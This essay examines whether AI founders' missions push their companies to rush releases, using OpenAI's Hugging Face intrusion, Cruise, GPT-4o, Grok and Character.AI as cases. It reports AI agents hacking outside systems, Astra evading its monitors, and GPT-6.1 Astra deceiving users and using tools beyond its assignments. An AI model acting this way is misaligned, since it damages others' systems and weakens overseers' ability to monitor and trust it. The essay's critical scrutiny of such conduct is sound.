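In August 2026, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve security, according to one of Reuters' sources. If so, much of the repair work came more than three and a half years after the first complaints and only weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and had kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted storage. The risk may therefore have been smaller than some of the complaints implied, or the company may have dealt with those complaints quietly.

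### Story or schedule?

As the *Times* describes the emails, executives cited the release date to justify their decision and did not tell the employees that patients were waiting for cures or that humanity's future depended on the launch. At SpaceX, by contrast, Moline says Shotwell told him he was losing his job for distracting people from Mars.

Employees told the *Times* that Altman was not closely involved in daily decisions about security, and that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of them. Brockman is a co-founder, so a founder was still responsible. Employees objected, but he and his colleagues had other priorities. Nobody in these accounts describes employees holding back out of devotion to him.

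Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A founder's story could still explain the schedule, since executives who believe that the world needs their product, or that a worse company will get there first, will set early dates. People rarely explain such beliefs in an email about testing. OpenAI's technical report can't settle the matter because, as Mowshowitz points out, it contains no employee's reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) doesn't fill this gap, since its three researchers had six days and studied the models' behavior.

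OpenAI mentions its mission in its summary of the incident, under the heading "The road ahead". It writes that AGI should benefit all of humanity and that its models' behavior fell well short of what it wants. The company uses the mission as a standard it failed to meet, then describes a training pause that came at significant cost.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that in the weeks after the intrusion, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. These companies have very different leaders and tell different stories about AI, so no single founder's personality can explain all the incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, nevertheless considered OpenAI's safeguards especially poor. OpenAI had the most known cases of worrying behavior by the *Times*'s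 count, though a company that looks harder or discloses more will also have more known cases.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI told the public about the intrusion quickly but took longer to admit that it had missed warnings. In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert, but neither the announcement nor the updates a week later mentioned the May observation, the June alert or the July 5 incident. Fortune (2026) reported that on July 23 Brockman avoided journalists' questions by saying that the investigation was still under way.

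ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release more details so that others in the industry could study them. OpenAI published them on August 26, five weeks after the first announcement. Investigators need time to be accurate, and the leaders writing in July may not yet have heard what had happened in May. They did know about what happened on July 5, but may not have seen how it was connected.

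OpenAI published two documents on August 26 that differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter summary that they "should have". The second wording is closer to an admission of fault, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it, since state attorneys general were already asking about the incident.

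Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also credit OpenAI with inviting outside researchers, but object that the company could decide who investigated and what the investigators saw. A company that wanted to hide the missed warnings could probably have done so for longer.

### Cruise in 2023

Kyle Vogt made a more concrete promise than Altman's. Vogt, who co-founded the driverless-taxi company Cruise in 2013 and later returned as its chief executive, argued that driverless cars would save many of the more than 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. In July 2023 Cruise, which was owned mainly by General Motors, ran full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". Its rival Waymo has since reported far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have, which lends Vogt's promise some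 support. But like any promise to save lives, it made each month of caution seem to cause more deaths.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

By the time Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the accident, more than 100 of its employees knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that Cruise staff meant to show officials the full video and "let the video speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the end clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they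 had missed.

The company also kept giving reporters a statement that left out the dragging after its leaders had learned of it. The leaders were intent on correcting news stories that wrongly blamed their car for a crash the human driver had started, and this concern seems to have distracted them from what their car did next.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on October 13. Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software that had made the car pull over. The repair came about five weeks after Cruise recognized the problem, and mostly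 after the suspension.

Vogt resigned that month. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel published its findings, blaming poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive officials. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A company can file a false report without anyone planning to deceive, but the admission and the fact that Cruise paid for the investigation are reasons to treat the law firm's gentler conclusion with some caution.

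Vogt's story is easier to find in this record than Altman's is in the emails about testing, but it still isn't explicit. The law firm did not conclude that employees withheld information about the dragging because they believed they were saving lives. A company that thinks its critics are costing lives would be likely to develop an "us versus them" attitude, but companies with no mission also resent their regulators. Cruise's business plan gave it a similar reason to say little, since it needed permits to expand to many cities.

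Cruise's response to an earlier warning fits its business plan better. In November 2023, *The Intercept* reported, based on internal documents, that Cruise knew its cars might not drive cautiously enough around children and had kept them on the road while it worked on the problem. Cruise replied that its cars did detect children and that the risk was very low. Taking the cars off the road would have interrupted the company's expansion and, by Vogt's argument, left more children at risk from human drivers.

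### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were much more careful with a different kind of flaw when unreleased models at each company separately found weaknesses in existing encryption. They told the US government before announcing the discovery in a joint statement on December 5, 2026. They named no algorithms, withheld the methods and restricted access to the findings within their own companies.

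Security researchers call this approach coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, and publishes the details only when attackers can no longer do much with them. This repair will take a long time because so many organizations have to replace their encryption. The two companies said that newer US standards were unaffected and that they would finish switching to them in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. On December 2, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and agreed that it posed no immediate threat.

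The companies haven't published when their models first found the weaknesses, so outsiders can't yet tell how long they waited before informing the government. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but warned against assuming that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

This case shows that the two companies can put caution ahead of publicity when they recognize a danger. It is a weaker test of how they treat flaws in their own products. Other people designed the vulnerable algorithms, so neither company had to admit a mistake or withdraw a product. The announcement also showed how capable their models had become, which strengthens both salvation framing and danger framing, so responsible conduct also served the founders' stories. At Cruise and in OpenAI's testing, by contrast, acting on the warning would have meant delay.

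### Reports from outside

People outside a company have no schedule to protect and no founder to please, which makes them useful critics if the company will listen. Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argued that AI companies were far behind the software industry in handling outside reports. They made three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting AI flaws and follow agreed rules while looking for them.
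- Companies should accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules.
- A shared center should pass each report to every company it might affect, because one model's flaw often appears in others.

OpenAI has adopted part of the second proposal. It already paid outsiders for finding security vulnerabilities, and in March it opened a public program for safety problems that don't qualify as vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the new program covers design or implementation flaws that lead to material harm, and that OpenAI's safety and security teams can transfer reports between the two programs. This should help researchers whose discoveries don't fit the older categories.

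A company that has a program for reporting flaws may still treat the people who report them badly. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI's systems. The Hacker News reports that, by the researchers' account, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. But according to 凤凰网, Stuckey also criticized them scornfully in a shared chat channel for going to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI handled the repair very well, but Stuckey's criticism could easily have discouraged further reports.

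Stuckey had some grounds for complaint, because the researchers had also tested a forum that OpenAI's program did not cover. The company specified that its payment was not for that testing. Longpre and colleagues' first proposal is meant to prevent such disputes by settling in advance what researchers may do.

Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, had the opposite experience that September. His team found a flaw that could expose all of a ChatGPT user's private chats to an attacker who had already compromised the user's device. Wardle said the report went unhandled in the official program until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

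Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, but OpenAI began its own investigation only after the alert of July 19. The two companies made the connection the next day by comparing stolen credentials. A shared center that already held OpenAI's evidence from the July 5 incident might have made the connection sooner. It could also have warned Anthropic and Meta to check their own tests.

But no outside researcher could have reported the signs of May and June, because they appeared in private tests of an unreleased model. The public has to rely on staff to report such cases, or on laws that require companies to do so. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the worst, according to Fortune (2026). In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in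 which its agents had hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. Two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

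## Does belief in the mission lead to earlier releases?

OpenAI, xAI and the role-play chatbot company Character.AI have all released products sooner than some of their staff or critics thought safe. Their leaders often cite a mission to explain why the public should have a product, but people explaining the timing of a launch mostly mention competitors. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one model and canceled another, so the same company can also act cautiously under the same mission.

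### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that it can learn only a limited amount from testing. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, describes the March 2025 post on safety in which the company made this case. OpenAI argued that AGI will arrive through continuous improvement rather than a sudden leap. If it came as a leap, a company would learn little from today's models about the dangerous model that followed, and would have to practice by treating weak systems with "outsized caution".

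Releasing AI systems in small steps lets companies find problems while they are still minor and use what they learn in the next release. It also gives schools, courts and other institutions time to adapt.

This works only if consecutive models are similar, failures are small enough to recover from, and the company notices them quickly. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that the method suits frequent releases with minor changes, but he doubted that OpenAI's future models would be that similar.

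An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, shows both sides of the argument. The update made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. But the company later admitted that some expert testers had thought the model's behavior felt slightly off before launch. OpenAI had released the update anyway because other tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The company already had a warning from its own testers, so it didn't need the public to discover the problem.

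### Brundage and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, liked most of the March 2025 post but objected to its account of GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI had withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, and many researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger. In the post, OpenAI largely sided with those critics and attributed its caution to the old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

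Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, said this belief had nothing to do with it. He thought the staged release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI shared lessons at each step. He also thought the new version of events would make concerns seem alarmist, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and that without such evidence the company would "just keep shipping".

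The burden of proof matters because safety tests often give unclear results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each build 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and get the same test results. Testing correctly shows that 4 are dangerous and 50 are safe. The other 46 are uncertain, and 6 of those are dangerous. If the first company releases anything it can't show to be dangerous, it will release 96 models, including the 6 dangerous ones. If the second releases only what it can show to be safe, it will release 50 and hold back 40 harmless ones.

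Someone who believes that each harmless model would save lives will see 40 needless delays as very harmful. Belief in a grand promise can therefore shift the burden of proof without anyone disputing a test result. But Brundage's evidence for such a shift at OpenAI was the wording of one post, which is a poor guide to what a company does. OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

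David Robinson made a stronger objection when he resigned from OpenAI, writing in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026, that the company's culture was broken. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

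Robinson conceded that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but he argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). One of his examples was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Another was a hypothetical case in which autonomous agents behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

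If each launch had a 10% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one over 12 launches would be about 72%. If the possible damage also doubled each time, a failure at the twelfth launch would do slightly more harm than failures at all 11 earlier launches combined, so a good record so far would be little comfort. But if OpenAI learned enough from each launch to halve the chance of failure at the next one, the expected harm from each launch would stay constant. The underlying disagreement between Robinson and OpenAI is whether safeguards are improving as fast as the potential damage grows.

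Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants and busy airports, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do". He also wants a new science of controlling autonomous agents, which suggests that those other people have only part of the knowledge needed. Aviation and nuclear power also learned many of their rules from accidents. They differ from AI mainly in how much they must demonstrate about safety before exposing the public to risk.

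An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This was accurate about recent events, since OpenAI had done both in the previous two months. The spokesperson also said the company was tightening the security of its research systems and working more with outside testers. The reply doesn't address Robinson's point that the ordinary pace of launches leaves too little time for care.

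Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices". He blamed the sprint "from one launch to the next", which could result from either belief in the mission or ordinary ambition.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

The time OpenAI took over its early releases varied a lot. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls a six-month delay between finishing GPT-4 and launching it in March 2023. During that delay, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT with a weaker model. Brockman says the aim was to get the computer infrastructure working before GPT-4 arrived. Hao and Warzel reported a competitive motive in *The Atlantic*, writing that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was preparing its own chatbot. OpenAI may have had both motives.

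The company was less careful about its own approval process. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint safety board that was supposed to review new features. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that in late 2022 he told OpenAI's directors the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval.

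According to Hagey, Altman told Murati in 2023 that the legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4, didn't need the board's review. Jason Kwon, who oversaw that department, said he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Toner and Murati helped build the case for removing Altman, so they aren't neutral, but paperwork could confirm or refute most of these claims. None of these accounts gives any reason for skipping a review, including the mission.

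The reasons are clearer for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety team had about a week to test the model, and that the company invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives wanted to release the model before Google's annual developer conference, and that a fuller analysis after the launch found it had exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI disputed this.

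OpenAI launched GPT-4o in the second week of May, the day before Google's event. Altman wrote that day that putting very capable AI in people's hands free or cheaply was "a key part of our mission". He was explaining why the model was free to use, but OpenAI released it that week because it was rushing to beat Google.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself after long conversations with GPT-4o. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that it had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

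Testing time seems to have kept shrinking. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to evaluate a new OpenAI model, compared with months for GPT-4, and that people close to the company blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made its tests faster. The same month, it revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and to announce the decision publicly.

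Some disputes were about revenue. CNN (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. Altman had defended the plan on the principle that adults should be treated like adults. OpenAI accused Beiermeister of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", and said the firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. CNN presented the case as an example of conflict between safety staff and executives eager for revenue.

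### The pause of August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

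A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two reasons, the Hugging Face break-in and the early test results for Astra. The new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

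Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and that the framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. Altman announced the pause on social media, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained it to reporters. Neither said who made the decision. Under the framework, the company's leadership makes such decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, so Altman presumably at least agreed.

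*The Price of Safety Claims* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's pause with AI companies' earlier warnings about their own models, which often felt like showing off before a launch. It finds the actions OpenAI disclosed more convincing than Altman's statement. That seems right, since delaying a model costs a company far more than issuing a warning. But OpenAI had just had a very public accident, and breaking a written promise a month later would have looked terrible. OpenAI also continued smaller training runs and work on existing products during the pause.

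In its explanation, OpenAI wrote that alignment research was central to its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and that models had to behave better before training could proceed. Altman had used the same mission to explain a wide, free release in 2024.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said the old text, most of it from 2023, needed to cover more of the training process. That is plausible, but a company that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches the highest level they define can also loosen them. Outsiders should compare the two versions line by line.

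### GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after first reporting the danger. A few organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

This didn't break OpenAI's rules. A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and the company judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That phrase has no numerical threshold, so the decision depended on someone's judgment. The original 2023 framework was stricter in form, because it allowed a release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower on a four-level scale.

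OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026) present unusually detailed evidence for the company's judgment, including comparisons with its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests | It refused 91.5% of requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol | About one request in 12 still got past this layer |
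| Training Astra to stay within its authority | It never attacked the surrounding systems in a test where Sol, with production safeguards off, tried to in 56% of cases | OpenAI modeled the test on an accident it already understood |
| Automated monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions | The monitors can stop a task automatically | Astra sometimes evaded them when testers told it to, and its written reasoning revealed less than Sol's |
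| Limiting access to advanced hacking functions | Only a small group of testers had access at first | The limits also hinder people who defend computer systems |

The monitoring result is the most worrying, because OpenAI described monitoring as a second line of defense in case training failed. The company disclosed this weakness on launch day and said that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI launched Astra much more carefully than GPT-4o, which had a week of testing and early party invitations, but Astra was also a much more dangerous product.

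In the interview with Stratechery, Brockman said it was very important that a small number of labs not lock such abilities up forever, because a "broad distribution of power" was part of OpenAI's mission. He also argued that attackers will eventually get similar tools, so defenders need a head start, which he called "The Defender's Window". In his view, the industry's instinct to restrict earlier models had already left defenders with less time.

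This is the clearest example at OpenAI of someone using the mission to argue for release. Brockman's argument has some force, because hospitals and banks are left with unfixed flaws while they wait for such a tool. But it is a better argument for giving defenders access first, which OpenAI did, than for selling the model to ordinary subscribers the same month. His interviewer also asked why OpenAI hadn't used its own head start to test its security before the Hugging Face break-in. Brockman replied that OpenAI had begun building a safer testing environment early in the year and that the earlier models would have helped much less.

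*OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes the release to "years of research and big bets" in its headline. That would be a poor reason to launch, because the company had already spent the money whether or not it launched, but it would explain why the company was eager to earn some of it back.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users accurately what it had done. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) adds that internal tests reportedly found more deception than in GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI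 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignments, without asking permission.

Jain gave safety as the only reason. As with the pause, OpenAI didn't say who had decided, so outsiders can't tell whether Altman led the decision, accepted it or had to be persuaded. Earlier in September he had joined Amodei in calling for slower AI development, so a launch that ignored bad test results would have embarrassed him.

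The timing counts in OpenAI's favor, because the company canceled the model the day before its annual developer conference, an ideal place to announce it. OpenAI also seems to have raised its standard since earlier in 2026, when it launched GPT-5.6 while acknowledging that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with previous models.

Canceling did less commercial harm than it might seem, though, because OpenAI still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before and two smaller GPT-6 models the previous week. The decision would be a harder test if a company had no other new product, a rival was about to launch and the model narrowly failed. By November 5, OpenAI was releasing another specialized model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it described as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That was one of the things GPT-6.1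 Astra had failed to do.

The cancellation is still the best evidence in this record that a safety test can stop a launch at a founder-led AI company. It is also evidence that leaders can believe in the mission and still accept delay, provided OpenAI's leaders believe in it as much as they say.

### xAI and Grok

Musk founded xAI to "understand the true nature of the universe". He argues that a truth-seeking AI will be safe, and that one trained to be polite about uncomfortable facts will learn to lie. In December 2022, before he started the company, he wrote that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". On this theory, some filters that other companies count as safety measures are hazards. A founder's mission can therefore change what staff regard as safe, as well as how much risk they accept.

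xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized this, and one of them called it reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. It published a report about six weeks later. Other companies have also been late or selective. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, arguing that it wasn't among the most advanced models.

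xAI gave no public reason for launching first and reporting later, so any answer is a guess. It was a young company trying to catch up with larger rivals, which would be enough to explain it. Musk did discuss the risk at the launch event. He said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Few executives have stated such a high risk tolerance so plainly, although he may have been half joking.

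Grok's public failures began before that launch. In May 2025 it brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish those instructions and monitor the system around the clock. On July 8, the day before Grok 4 came out, Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The faulty instructions included one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, which is close to Musk's theory of what a truthful AI should do.

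The worst episode began in late December 2025, when X users had Grok edit photographs of real women and children to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers. The British government criticized this as turning the problem into a premium service. Days later, xAI blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

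Musk said British critics wanted an excuse for censorship. CNN had reported that he had been unhappy with restrictions on Grok's image generator shortly before the scandal, and that several members of xAI's small safety team had left. In February 2026, a former employee told *The Verge* that Musk was trying to make Grok more unhinged because he equated safety with censorship. These accounts are anonymous, but they match what Musk says in public.

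The mission is easier to see in these decisions than in most of OpenAI's. A revenue motive would also fit, since a permissive image generator attracts users and xAI briefly charged for access to it, but Musk explained the decisions in terms of speech.

xAI's written safety rules have improved more clearly than its conduct. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version in May and published it in August. None of this prevented the images that winter. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so the company now belongs to another business that Musk controls. In October 2026 a US appeals court blocked a Minnesota law against "nudified" photos in a lawsuit involving xAI, according to a headline in The Express Tribune.

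### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built an advanced chatbot at Google and wanted to release it to the public. Google's executives refused, at least once saying that it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022. Shazeer later complained that large companies see "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun, and said he wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology.

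He also gave a humanitarian reason, telling the *Washington Post* in 2022 that millions of people were isolated or lonely and needed someone to talk to, and that he wanted to build a product that could help them now. This is a modest version of salvation framing, and like larger versions, it makes delaying a release seem unkind.

Shazeer also thought the danger was small. In a 2023 interview, he said that a company building an AI doctor would have to move slowly because false information could hurt someone. He said it could launch an AI friend very fast, because a friend is just entertainment and may make things up. His reasoning resembled the delay rule, with a low estimate of the harm. That estimate turned out to be flawed, because a lonely teenager may depend on an AI friend more than on an AI doctor.

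In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that they had knowingly released a dangerous product to children. Other families later sued too, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had also died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims.

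Character.AI added warnings and parental controls, and in November 2025, more than three years after launch, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with families in four states on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

In August 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire back its founders. Google had by then given up much of its earlier caution. It had opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

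## Can a founder who warns of danger make a company more careful?

Charismatic leaders can also persuade people to take fewer risks. Researchers have found this in workplaces and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among AI companies, Anthropic is the best test, because the danger of AI is central to Amodei's explanation of why the company exists. Its record is mixed. It has held back a dangerous model and its staff criticize it openly, but in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

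### Bosses who ask for safety

A boss who practices safety-specific transformational leadership inspires people to avoid accidents, for example by explaining why safety matters and praising someone who finds a safer way to do a job. Barling, Loughlin and Kelloway (2002), in *Development and test of a model linking safety-specific transformational leadership*, used data from 174 restaurant workers to test a model of how this might reduce injuries. In the model, workers with such a boss think the company takes safety more seriously and watch for hazards more closely themselves, so they have fewer mishaps and therefore fewer injuries. The model fitted the data well.

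A second study, of 164 young workers in various jobs, gave similar results and also linked injuries to having more work than one can manage. An AI company that overloads its staff in the rush to a launch could therefore undo the safety gains from its founder's speeches. Neither study can fully rule out that having few accidents makes a boss look safety-minded, rather than the other way around.

*Safety leadership* (Clarke, 2013) combined earlier studies and distinguished between following safety rules and voluntarily helping with safety. Inspiring leaders mainly encouraged voluntary help. Leaders who set clear expectations and checked whether people met them did more to get the rules followed, and combining both styles seemed best. *The Effect of Safety Leadership on Safety Participation of Employee* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) combined 35 samples and also found that inspiring leaders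 did more to encourage voluntary help than leaders who checked on people did. Passive leaders had no effect.

A founder's warnings might therefore lead engineers to volunteer for safety work, but someone still has to check that they finish every required test. In Clarke's analysis, leaders influenced voluntary help entirely through employees' impressions of how much the company cared about safety. If that is right, warnings will do little at a company where staff see launches go ahead despite them.

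### When inspiration raises risk tolerance

Inspiration that isn't about safety has less reliable effects. For *Divergent effects of transformational leadership on safety compliance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 309 workers at a large Chinese construction company twice, two months apart. They expected an inspiring supervisor to affect rule-following in two opposite ways. Workers might feel indebted to the supervisor and follow the rules in return. But a supervisor who talks about a bright future might also draw their attention to possible gains and away from what could go wrong, so they might accept more risk, such as working on a building without safety nets.

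Both effects appeared but were small. For each extra point workers gave their supervisor on a five-point scale, their rule-following score (also out of five) rose by 0.07 through obligation and fell by 0.03 through risk tolerance. The balance depended on whether workers thought management cared about safety.

| Effect on rule-following | Workers who saw little concern for safety | Workers who saw a lot of concern |
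|---|---|---|
| Through obligation to the supervisor | +0.07 | +0.16 |
| Through tolerance of risk | −0.05 | +0.02 (may be zero) |
| Both together | +0.02 | +0.18 |

This is the closest workplace research comes to the claim that salvation framing makes people accept more risk. It suggests that the effect exists but is weak, and that a company can prevent it by visibly caring about safety. But workers who saw more concern for safety also tolerated more risk and followed the rules no better, which doesn't fit this account. The data were also all self-reported by workers at a single company.

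### The governors

The largest study of charisma and caution took place outside the workplace. In *Combating COVID-19 with charisma* (2023), Ulrich Jensen and colleagues examined American governors' speeches from the start of the pandemic. They used an algorithm to score 350 speeches from all 50 governors for charismatic tactics, according to Arizona State University's *New study shows how charisma affects politicians’ ability to influence public behavior* (2023). They then used smartphone location data to see how many people stayed home.

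More people stayed home the day after a governor gave a more charismatic speech, regardless of the governor's party. The researchers estimated that governors could have saved 5,350 lives between late February and mid-May 2020 if their charisma scores had been one standard deviation higher. About 85,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by mid-May, so this would have reduced deaths by roughly 6%.

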